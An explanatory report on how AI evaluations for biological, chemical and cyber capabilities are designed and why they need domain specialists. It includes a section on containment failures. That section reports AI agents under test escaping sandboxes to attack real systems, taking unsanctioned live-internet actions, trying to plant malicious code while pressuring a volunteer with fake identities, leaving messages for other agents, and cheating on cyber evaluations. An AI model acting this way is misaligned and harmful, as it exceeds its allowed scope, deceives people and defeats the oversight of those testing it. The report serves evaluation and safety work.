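# Why AI evaluation needs specialists from other fields, and how evaluation teams are organised

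## What an AI evaluation measures and where specialist knowledge enters

An AI evaluation is a planned test used to support a claim about an AI system's capability, safety or performance. Companies evaluate models before releasing them, governments test how models might help an attacker, and medical device makers test the AI in their products before selling them. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Others give participants the system and measure how well they do with it.

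Machine learning engineers know how to run the system. A specialist, meaning a person trained in the field being tested, such as virology or network security, is often needed to judge whether the tasks resemble real work and whether the answers are correct. The division of labour is easiest to see by following an evaluation through its six steps: state the claim, choose tasks that represent it, set the conditions, run the system, score the output, and infer something about the world.

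*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of roughly the claim "this model would help a novice do laboratory work". The research group Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half of them could use only the internet, and the rest could also use large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

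### State the claim

The claim is too vague to test without specifying what the help is compared with and how much help would matter. To specify these, evaluators need a *threat model*, a stated account of who could cause harm, by what route, and which steps an AI system would make easier. For example, a lone graduate with no laboratory training might try to grow a dangerous virus, using the model in place of the supervisor who would normally teach the techniques.

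Developers write such claims into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which depends on "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a non-expert. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. If 30 out of 100 novices finish a procedure with a search engine, and 45 out of 100 finish it with both a search engine and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

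An engineer can calculate the 15 points but cannot judge whether they are "material". That depends on how many people might try, what else would stop them, and how bad a success would be, which are questions for biosecurity analysts. Some of the information needed to answer them is secret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the most advanced models since November 2023, notes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that detailed work on threat models often needs highly sensitive information about the people who might do harm. Active Site consulted a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts on its design.

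Even the word "uplift" needs defining, because two organisations can use it for quantities that can't sensibly be compared. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how organisations use it. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while AISI uses the word in relation to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next, with no human participants.

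### Choose tasks that stand for it

Evaluators can't ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use safer stand-ins. AISI says it has to check with domain experts that a stand-in is a fair one. This is a check of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk it is said to measure. A vocabulary quiz has poor construct validity as a test of laboratory skill, because people can pass it without any laboratory experience.

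*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two ways an evaluation can lose construct validity. The tasks may cover only the part of the work that a model makes easier, such as writing a plan but not carrying it out. Scores may also rise for an irrelevant reason, such as when a model's fluent, wordy answer impresses the marker even though the science in it is no better.

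Active Site gave participants physical tasks with a goal but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant items. A supervisor would normally make those choices for a beginner, so leaving them to the participants brings the test closer to the threat model. The team left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real novice would also have to do, and simplified some procedures.

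Someone who has done the work is the right person to judge whether such cuts matter, but specialists can still misjudge how hard a task is. Hong and colleagues expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, because people usually learn it at a mentor's side, but the novices did much better than expected. Other tasks were far harder than the experts and pilot tests had indicated. These misjudgements are a reason to ask evaluators to show their reasoning. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that they disclose how they chose the tasks and whether they consulted domain experts.

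### Set the conditions

A score means little without something to compare it with. A *human baseline* is a measurement of how well people with stated skills perform the same tasks, or how long they take. For example, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In Active Site's trial, the internet-only group served as the baseline.

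Somebody then has to decide who counts as a novice. Active Site admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Of those who joined, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Biosecurity specialists could disagree about whether a biology student in Boston is a good stand-in for the person in the threat model. Convenient alternatives may be worse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that employees of AI companies may have more technical skill than many likely attackers, and that people with security clearance may know too much about the subject.

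*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that no single design is right and that design choices, including the number of participants, should follow from the threat model. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the size of the group using AI should be roughly the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI system after a recent failure. If that probability is one in 50, the group needs about 50 people. Choosing the group size may look like a purely statistical decision, but under this rule it also depends on a guess about how persistent an attacker would be.

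Evaluators also need to get the model to show its full ability in a test, using prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts. This work is called *elicitation*. AISI staff once spent two weeks improving the instructions and software tools around a model, without changing the model itself, and its success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. In a 2026 post, AISI also reported that raising the limit on computing power for AI agents changes their measured capability.

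Elicitation is mostly engineering work, but the threat model determines how much of it is appropriate. A well-funded state laboratory would get more out of a model than a beginner would. For a claim about beginners, AISI suggests prompts that reflect a beginner's inexperience, perhaps copied from recorded conversations. Active Site let participants write their own prompts after a four-hour course, with the models' safety filters off. Of the participants with access to LLMs, 40% never uploaded an image. The trial therefore measured what these novices got out of the models, which may be much less than the models could have provided.

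### Run the system

Machine learning knowledge is most useful for running an evaluation. If the evaluation is a set of written questions, engineers send them to the model, record the answers and repeat the process. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model.

Studies with human participants raise problems that researchers in medicine and psychology know better than AI researchers do. People in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot, and developers may update their models halfway through. Either can undermine a study's internal validity, the basis for concluding that access to AI caused a difference between the groups. In its trial, Active Site blocked LLMs on the internet-only group's devices and network, but 4 of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The LLM group gained access to two newly released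 models during the trial. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and two couriers carried the samples so that the staff who assessed them couldn't tell which group had produced them.

Some decisions have to be made before a committee can meet. So few participants passed the first task that on the second day the team added a lower threshold for moving on to the next ones. A laboratory biologist can say whether someone who meets the lower threshold is ready to continue, and a trial statistician can judge whether the change damages the comparison.

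### Score the output

Active Site defined success with laboratory measurements, such as the share of cells still alive. Because of limits in its experimental set-up, the team lowered one of the thresholds after the trial had finished, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group. Only someone who knows what yield to expect from such a set-up can judge whether a change like this is reasonable or merely convenient.

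Grading written answers also requires specialists. AISI often uses an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Domain experts write the marking scheme that the judge follows, and AISI calibrates the judge's marks against those of human experts.

A scoring choice that looks clerical can change the explanation of a whole study. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the Active Site records with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For one task, participants had to choose the right materials before starting the hands-on part. The original scoring counted 56 of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials as having requested the correct ones. But many had asked for several candidates at once, and their notebooks showed they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had begun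 the hands-on part with materials and a method that could have worked.

Twelve people succeeded at the task. If that is 12 out of 56, the success rate is 21%, and poor manual skill looks like the main obstacle. If it is 12 out of 29, the rate is 41%, and bad advice from the models seems to explain a good part of the failures. The original count of requests was accurate, but it took people who could read a laboratory notebook to notice that requests were the wrong thing to count.

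### Infer something about the world

Steph Batalis is a biochemist who writes for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), she argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments, and that an experiment can rarely measure directly what people care about. She proposes asking two questions from her graduate-school journal club: what was actually measured, and what claims does that support?

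Her laboratory example is a drug that appears to suppress the production of a protein, because a test showed less of the protein in treated cells. The test measured only the amount of protein, so the cells might be making less of it or breaking it down faster.

AI evaluations have the same gap. Many people who couldn't name the capital of Laos unprompted would pick Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome, so multiple-choice and open-ended scores are different kinds of evidence. Batalis's biological case is closer to the worked example. She points out that a model's ability to find errors that testers have planted in published laboratory protocols is no direct evidence that it can help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment. A careful reader can find a planted error in the text, but an experiment may fail even when the protocol is perfect, for example because of a contaminated bottle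 that the user never thought to mention.

Batalis holds that an evaluation can be well designed and informative without supporting the broadest claim, and that evaluators who know where measurement stops and inference begins can tell which test to run next. She does not use the difference between a test and the real thing as an excuse to ignore unwelcome results.

Her questions resolve an apparent contradiction between studies of novices. AISI found that non-experts with access to AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study of 57 novices whose accuracy on computer-based biology tasks was 4.16 times as high with AI. In Active Site's laboratory, 5.2% of the LLM group completed the core sequence of tasks,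 against 6.6% of the internet group. The first two studies measured work on a screen and the third measured work at a bench, although a headline about "uplift for novices in biology" would fit all three.

Interpreting the Active Site result also takes a statistician. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. So few participants succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models did not help. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The trial also tested earlier models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so the result is little reassurance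 about current models.

Reporting scores more fully would make such inferences easier. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish results for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. If the AI does well alone but the pair does badly, the problem is probably in how people use the system, and a better interface could fix it.

### Why the need has grown

Chess players can test a program that only plays chess, but testing a general-purpose model requires specialists from many fields. AISI's programme, for example, covers chemistry, biology, cybersecurity, whether a model could copy itself, and how chatbots affect their users' emotions.

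Models' answers have also become harder to mark as they have improved. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, models first outscored experts at the start of 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to about 61%, against an expert baseline of 38%. In chemistry, where experts scored 48%, models were catching up quickly. The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also found that leading systems had exceeded PhD-level performance on science benchmarks, though they still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. An engineer could often recognise a plainly poor answer, but it takes a very good biologist to find one serious mistake in an answer that is otherwise better than most biologists would give.

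AISI's figures come from the first edition of its report, published in December 2025, which covers models released up to October of that year. AISI's blog listed no second edition in late November 2026, and the cybersecurity figures in particular are out of date. In the 2025 report, models could rarely get past the early stages of a simulated attack on a computer network. A year later, two OpenAI models solved the hardest such test AISI had designed, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test had taken five months to build and was solved the first time AISI used it.

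## Cybersecurity specialists: building realistic targets and testing safely

A cybersecurity evaluation measures how much of an attack on a computer system an AI model can carry out. Security specialists design the targets and interpret the results. They also have to contain the test, because a model that can break into a practice network can try to break into a real one. In 2026, models under test attacked real organisations several times. Irregular, one of the companies whose test environments failed, specialises in security.

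### Choosing the attack

Ghanem's talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute's specialists look for threats worth testing. They often have only a short time with a new model before its release. One of them plays an attacker of modest skill, tells the model his goal, asks for the steps, and asks follow-up questions about any that look worrying. This gives the team a sense of where to test more carefully, but not a score. The method needs someone who can tell whether a step would work or merely sounds technical.

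Specialists also decide what to leave out. AISI's cyber team cut back its experiments on fraud and on phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files, because, Ghanem says, there was already enough evidence for those risks. The team's practice networks start with the attacker already inside, so a model's success on one is not evidence that it could have broken in unaided.

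AISI bases these choices partly on information about existing threats from government partners such as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on security.

### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest target is a capture-the-flag puzzle. The designer hides a string of text, called the flag, on a computer with a deliberate weakness. Whoever finds the flag has solved the puzzle, so a program can mark thousands of attempts by comparing each submitted answer with the flag.

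People solve these puzzles in competitions that record how long each player took, so an evaluator who uses a public puzzle already has a human baseline. But players also publish their solutions, so a model may have seen them in training. AISI commissioned its own puzzles before it adapted any public ones, because its staff thought they knew better than a competition organiser which risks mattered. Nobody had played the new puzzles, so AISI had to find people to solve them to get a human baseline.

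A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how far a model got, so AISI's specialists divide a puzzle into checkpoints or study the record of what the model did. Sometimes a specialist gives the model hints as it works, to see how much help it needs to finish.

Ghanem's main complaint is that puzzles omit much of what makes a real attack hard. Most run on Linux servers, while many corporate machines run Windows. A puzzle usually has at most a handful of simulated machines that can all reach one another, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. Puzzles also have few false leads and rarely include the monitoring defenders use to spot intruders. Real attacks involve a lot of dull exploration, too. Nobody would put that in a game, but Ghanem thinks evaluators can learn a great deal from how models handle it.

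A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. A realistic one needs firewalls between its parts, several operating systems, and clues in one place that matter in another. Ghanem's example is a suspicious PDF on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. He says software that assembles ranges automatically from a stock of weaknesses struggles to produce such a coherent story.

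Success is also harder to define on a range than on a puzzle. Designers may need to check that data left the network, or that a simulated industrial controller changed what it was doing.

AISI found that cyber ranges built by others didn't quite fit its needs. Those made for training tend to steer the student towards one weakness, and others suit older kinds of AI. Ghanem says suitable ranges are scarce because people with the right skills are "busy defending the actual systems that look like this", which he thinks is probably a good thing.

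### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the AI agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, it must survey the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar software operates. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so an agent that stalls halfway still gets a meaningful score. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

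AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later version of Mythos Preview. It finished in 6 of 10 attempts, although ten attempts are too few to tell how much of the improvement was luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

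The average number of steps completed and the number of complete attacks matter for different threat models. If the concern is an agent working alone, it matters whether the agent finishes the attack. But an agent that reliably gets through 16 steps and then stalls may already be valuable to a skilled criminal who is supervising it and can help it past the obstacle.

Failures can mislead too. Another AISI range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI's staff saw that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure revealed little about its skill at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

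AISI has since moved on to harder tests, including the one that two OpenAI models solved the first time it was used. It has also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, quickly gain these abilities too. In a summary from summer 2026, AISI reports that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

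### Expert hours as a unit of difficulty

A score of 70% on easy puzzles and 30% on hard ones is difficult to interpret without a measure of their difficulty. Evaluators often measure difficulty by the time a human expert would need. They can then calculate a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model can complete with a given reliability.

AISI does this with its self-contained cyber tasks, but not its ranges. It assigns each task the time an expert would need, runs the models on all the tasks, and works out how the success rate changes with task length. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it estimated an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months,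 and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

The hours are often estimates, however. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. The problem is worst for long tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software work, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026, and had measured human times for only five of them. AISI has only six tasks that long and has timed people on few of them. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is also an estimate. Timing one person on it would take half a working week, and a decent baseline would need several people whose skills are in high demand.

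The effect of these errors depends on their pattern. If the experts overestimated how long every task takes by a factor of two, each model's time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. If they overestimated only the long tasks, recent models would look better relative to older ones, and progress would look faster than it is. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a twofold error in a recent model's horizon equals 4.7 months of apparent progress.

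Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. AISI notes that AI systems struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. One task might take a person ten hours because it is tedious, and another because it depends on an idea that takes most of a day to come up with. There is no reason to expect a model to find the two equally hard.

Time horizons also can't be measured once models can do every task in the collection. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of the long tasks every time, even under the token limit. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for such models. It keeps the limit to compare models over time, and accepts that the results understate what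 they can do.

Some evaluators might say these numbers are still worth having, and AISI's own checks give that view some support. When AISI left out any single model, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate collection of software tasks. These results are decent evidence of rapid progress, but much weaker evidence that a particular model can do 15 hours of expert work.

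### Whether it would work on a defended network

The Last Ones range has no active defenders and lacks some of the security software that companies often use. An agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, so it can try hundreds of passwords and lose only the tokens it uses. On a real network, someone might notice those attempts, lock the account and start looking for the intruder.

Because of these gaps, AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended company networks. It concludes that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended ones on its own once it has access.

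AISI had known about this problem since at least 2025, when Ghanem said in his talk that the ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check, and described plans to put realistic defensive tools in the ranges. More than a year later, AISI still listed active defences as in development. The delay is understandable given how much work a range takes, but the published results leave out a skill that AISI's own specialist considered central.

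Another AI model can act as the defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) pits an attacking agent against a defending agent, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. One of its scenarios is a technology company's network with about 20 machines in seven segments, and the attacker's score depends on how many machines it takes over completely. Unlike the target in The Last Ones, this one can respond to the attack. But the score also depends on how good the defender is, so a specialist would need to judge whether the AI defender behaves anything like a real security team.

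Results from a range without defenders could either overstate or understate what models can do. The missing defences make the range easier than many real networks, but AISI also expects that models would do better with more than 100 million tokens. Many organisations have weak defences, and an undefended range may be a fairly good test for claims about them.

Specialists also need to check how a model succeeded. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent's score may be a poor measure of the skill the designer wanted to test if the agent got the flag through an accidental flaw in the test. The evaluator also has a security incident if the shortcut runs through somebody else's computer.

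### Containing the model

An evaluator therefore also needs a threat model in which the agent under test is the attacker and the targets include the evaluator's own systems and everyone else's. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.

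The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment that should stop a program from affecting anything outside it. Even a sandbox that does this can reveal information about the outside to the program. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

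Worse failures came to light that summer. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the cybersecurity trade publication SC Media, describes several. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems from test environments run by another company. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

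OpenAI disclosed a similar case in an environment run by Irregular. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did. The practice target's made-up name happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular later said that the same fault in one test scenario had caused all the incidents its customers disclosed. Irregular fixed the fault and notified the affected parties.

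In a separate incident, models escaped from an isolated test in OpenAI's own environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The SC Media commentary rightly warns against treating the two incidents as the same. Irregular's environment had a connection that should not have been there, while the models in OpenAI's environment found a way through a barrier.

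AISI's incident in July differed from the others because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so that they would have what a human attacker would have, including the ability to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff were comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

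In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

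The runs were not independent, so 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would do this. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. An agent also left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

AISI gives several reasons for what happened. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could only solve the challenge by going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid real targets or social engineering (manipulating people to get access). But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

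### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had completed a first phase of security work, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluations. It had made the three changes that it promised in the incident report:

- It tightened control over internet access. Under the plan in the incident report, staff must justify giving an agent access, where previously it could be the default.
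- It introduced monitoring that follows a test as it runs. The aim is to flag or block actions outside the scope of the test as they happen.
- It reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. The incident report had called for extra checks that the instructions are correct and that an agent can solve the task by the intended route.

The timeline shows the need for live monitoring. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC, said after the incidents that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

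Tests with tighter internet controls may underestimate a model, because real attackers can look things up and download tools. AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by using fine-grained controls, such as letting an agent reach some parts of the internet but not others. It is too early to know how much capability such tests will miss.

### Whether more security staff would have prevented the incidents

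Irregular's case casts doubt on the idea that these organisations needed more security specialists. Its business is testing AI models for cyber capabilities, and AISI had worked with it on research into how larger token budgets affect results. Even so, one of its environments was connected to the internet when its customers thought it was closed.

AISI also had expertise, with a security team and close links to the NCSC, and it says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Earlier in July, its engineers had described using frontier models to search their research platform for configuration mistakes. But the internet access in the cyber test would not have looked like a mistake, because staff had chosen to allow it. They had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, as AISI admits, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.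 Additional specialists who shared the same assumption would probably have left the connection open too.

Extra people could have helped if they had the right jobs. Someone watching the runs live might have stopped the agent on the first day. A specialist who had not written the task could have tried to solve it from the agent's instructions, and might have noticed that the instructions were wrong. Trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before each run might have been enough to catch the fault at Irregular. An engineer can do this in a few minutes, but someone has to be responsible for it.

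One faulty scenario affected several AI developers because they had all used the same supplier, Irregular. More staff at each developer would not have removed this shared dependence. The SC Media commentary proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of the environment, network rules and safeguards for every run. Customers should also have a right to know when the evaluator finds a fault in an environment they used, even if it was found in someone else's test. These measures would make it much easier to find related incidents after the first one, though they would not prevent the first.

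In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended similar checks in ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they advise organisations to design their controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should attack their own controls before relying on them and bring in independent auditors.

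None of the accounts described here compares incident rates at organisations with more and fewer security staff, so the effect of staffing alone remains a matter of judgement. The known causes of incidents suggest that a test needs someone to verify that the environment matches its description, someone to watch the test, and someone with the authority to stop it. The American practices give the final decision to senior leaders, who should allow a test to start or resume only if they are satisfied with the risk.

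## Biologists and chemists: questions, expert comparisons and laboratory trials

A model on a cyber range can attempt a whole attack against a copy of the target. Biologists and chemists have no safe equivalent, so they collect evidence about parts of the problem. Written questions usually take the least work, because evaluators who have them can reuse them on every new model. Comparisons with experts take more, because people with years of laboratory experience have to answer the same questions or spend days probing the model. Trials in which people do laboratory work take the most time and organisation.

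### Questions about experiments that went wrong

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025), who write for the research institute Epoch AI, looked at how eight AI developers tested their models for biological risk. Three public benchmarks came up most often, and Ho and Berg thought SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was much more informative about real risk than the other two.

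The VCT mostly tests troubleshooting. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, explains that the model gets a laboratory scenario and has to work out which factors to change. In a harmless example, a student's cells keep dying the day after she thaws them. The question might list several changes she could make, and the model would have to pick every one that would help.

Textbooks are often little use here. People learn the answer by ruining a few batches of cells or by asking a more experienced colleague. Biologists call this kind of know-how, which people rarely write down, *tacit knowledge*. SecureBio wanted questions whose answers nobody could simply look up online, and these are hard to write without having done the work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts both developed and reviewed the questions.

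Specialists also had to decide how hazardous the topics of the questions should be. SecureBio chose laboratory methods with *dual-use* potential, which serve legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm. It left out general molecular biology, which would reveal little about the risk, and anything overtly hazardous. A high score is therefore evidence of relevant knowledge, but only indirect evidence that a model could help someone carry out a whole attack.

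The answer format affects how often a model can get credit by guessing. In SecureBio's recommended version, a model gets credit only if it identifies the full set of correct options. With five options, there are 31 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 20% for a question that asks for a single correct option out of five.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, show how the choice of question format can hide progress. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, it used the single-answer format, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had also used an early variant with slightly different questions. Someone who read only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better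 than o1 at virology.

Questions also lose their value if the answers appear in models' training data. SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the shared ones. A model that did much better on the shared tasks would probably have been trained on them.

### Dual-use questions in chemistry

Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI developers, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October 2026. The US government's centre for testing advanced AI, part of the standards institute NIST, worked with Scale on the benchmark and chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts curated the 600 questions and that evaluators with PhD-level training reviewed them. The questions cover areas such as molecular design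 and synthesis procedures. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best scored roughly 67%.

DualChem also compares how serious experts and models consider the dual-use concern in each question, which a right-or-wrong score would miss. The models' ratings often differed significantly from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

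This is a useful finding about safeguards, but it depends on the experts' ratings being sound, and chemists can reasonably disagree about the danger of a procedure that has both good and bad uses. Sehwag says Scale wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. But the accuracy figures measure how well models answer questions, and a novice may not know which question to ask.

### What happens when reviewers have only minutes

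Even a very difficult benchmark can be misleading if a large share of its answer key is wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions at roughly PhD level, assembled with help from many outside contributors. The organisers wanted questions that the leading models of the time would fail.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that didn't need an image. It checked the answers using its own literature-search agent and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit found published research that directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The verdict on the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

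The organisers probably made this worse by keeping only the questions that models failed. Suppose contributors send in 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong official answer. Models get 90% of the 950 sound questions right, so 95 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain too, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The error rate rises from 5% to about 34%. These numbers are invented, but this kind of selection does concentrate mistakes.

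Expert review is supposed to remove those mistakes, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check the answer. An hour on each of the 321 questions would have taken one specialist about eight working weeks. That is a lot of expert time, but it seems worth spending to avoid publishing a test on which a chemist who answered every question correctly would lose almost a third of the marks.

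The 30% figure should be treated with some caution, because a published paper can contradict a correct answer and FutureHouse relied partly on an AI agent to find the contradictions. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the benchmark, later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%. On the health-related questions, the figure rose from 18% to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag an answer. The estimated error rate therefore depends on how many specialists review each question and what happens when they disagree. Even an 18% error rate makes small differences between strong models hard to interpret.

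The VCT's answer key may also be wrong, since experts with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own areas. This is less likely because the all-or-nothing format lowers scores, and because models from several developers now match the key far more often than they would by guessing. They would be unlikely to do that if many of the answers were arbitrary, unless they had seen the key.

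### Comparing models with virologists

A virologist who has spent twenty years on plant viruses may know little about growing human viruses, so testing every virologist on every question would produce an unfairly low human baseline. SecureBio's comparison therefore tests experts on questions in their own speciality. Because the experts answer different questions, their average score can't be compared directly with a model's score on the full test, so SecureBio also calculates the share of experts a model outscores.

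GPT-4o matched the median virologist on this measure. According to METR, o3 outscored 94% of virologists in early 2025. That result drew a lot of attention, but newer models have since scored higher.

SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filters that block biological content switched off. The later version scored 52.0% on the VCT and beat every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to do so. GPT-5.5 also beat the experts on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology, work with selected human pathogens, and knowledge that only a handful of leading biologists have.

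Once a model has beaten everyone, its percentile can't rise any further, so the measure will not separate GPT-5.5 from its successors. Some of the human samples are also small. On the 96-question rare-knowledge test, the model beat all but one expert, and that expert had answered only two questions.

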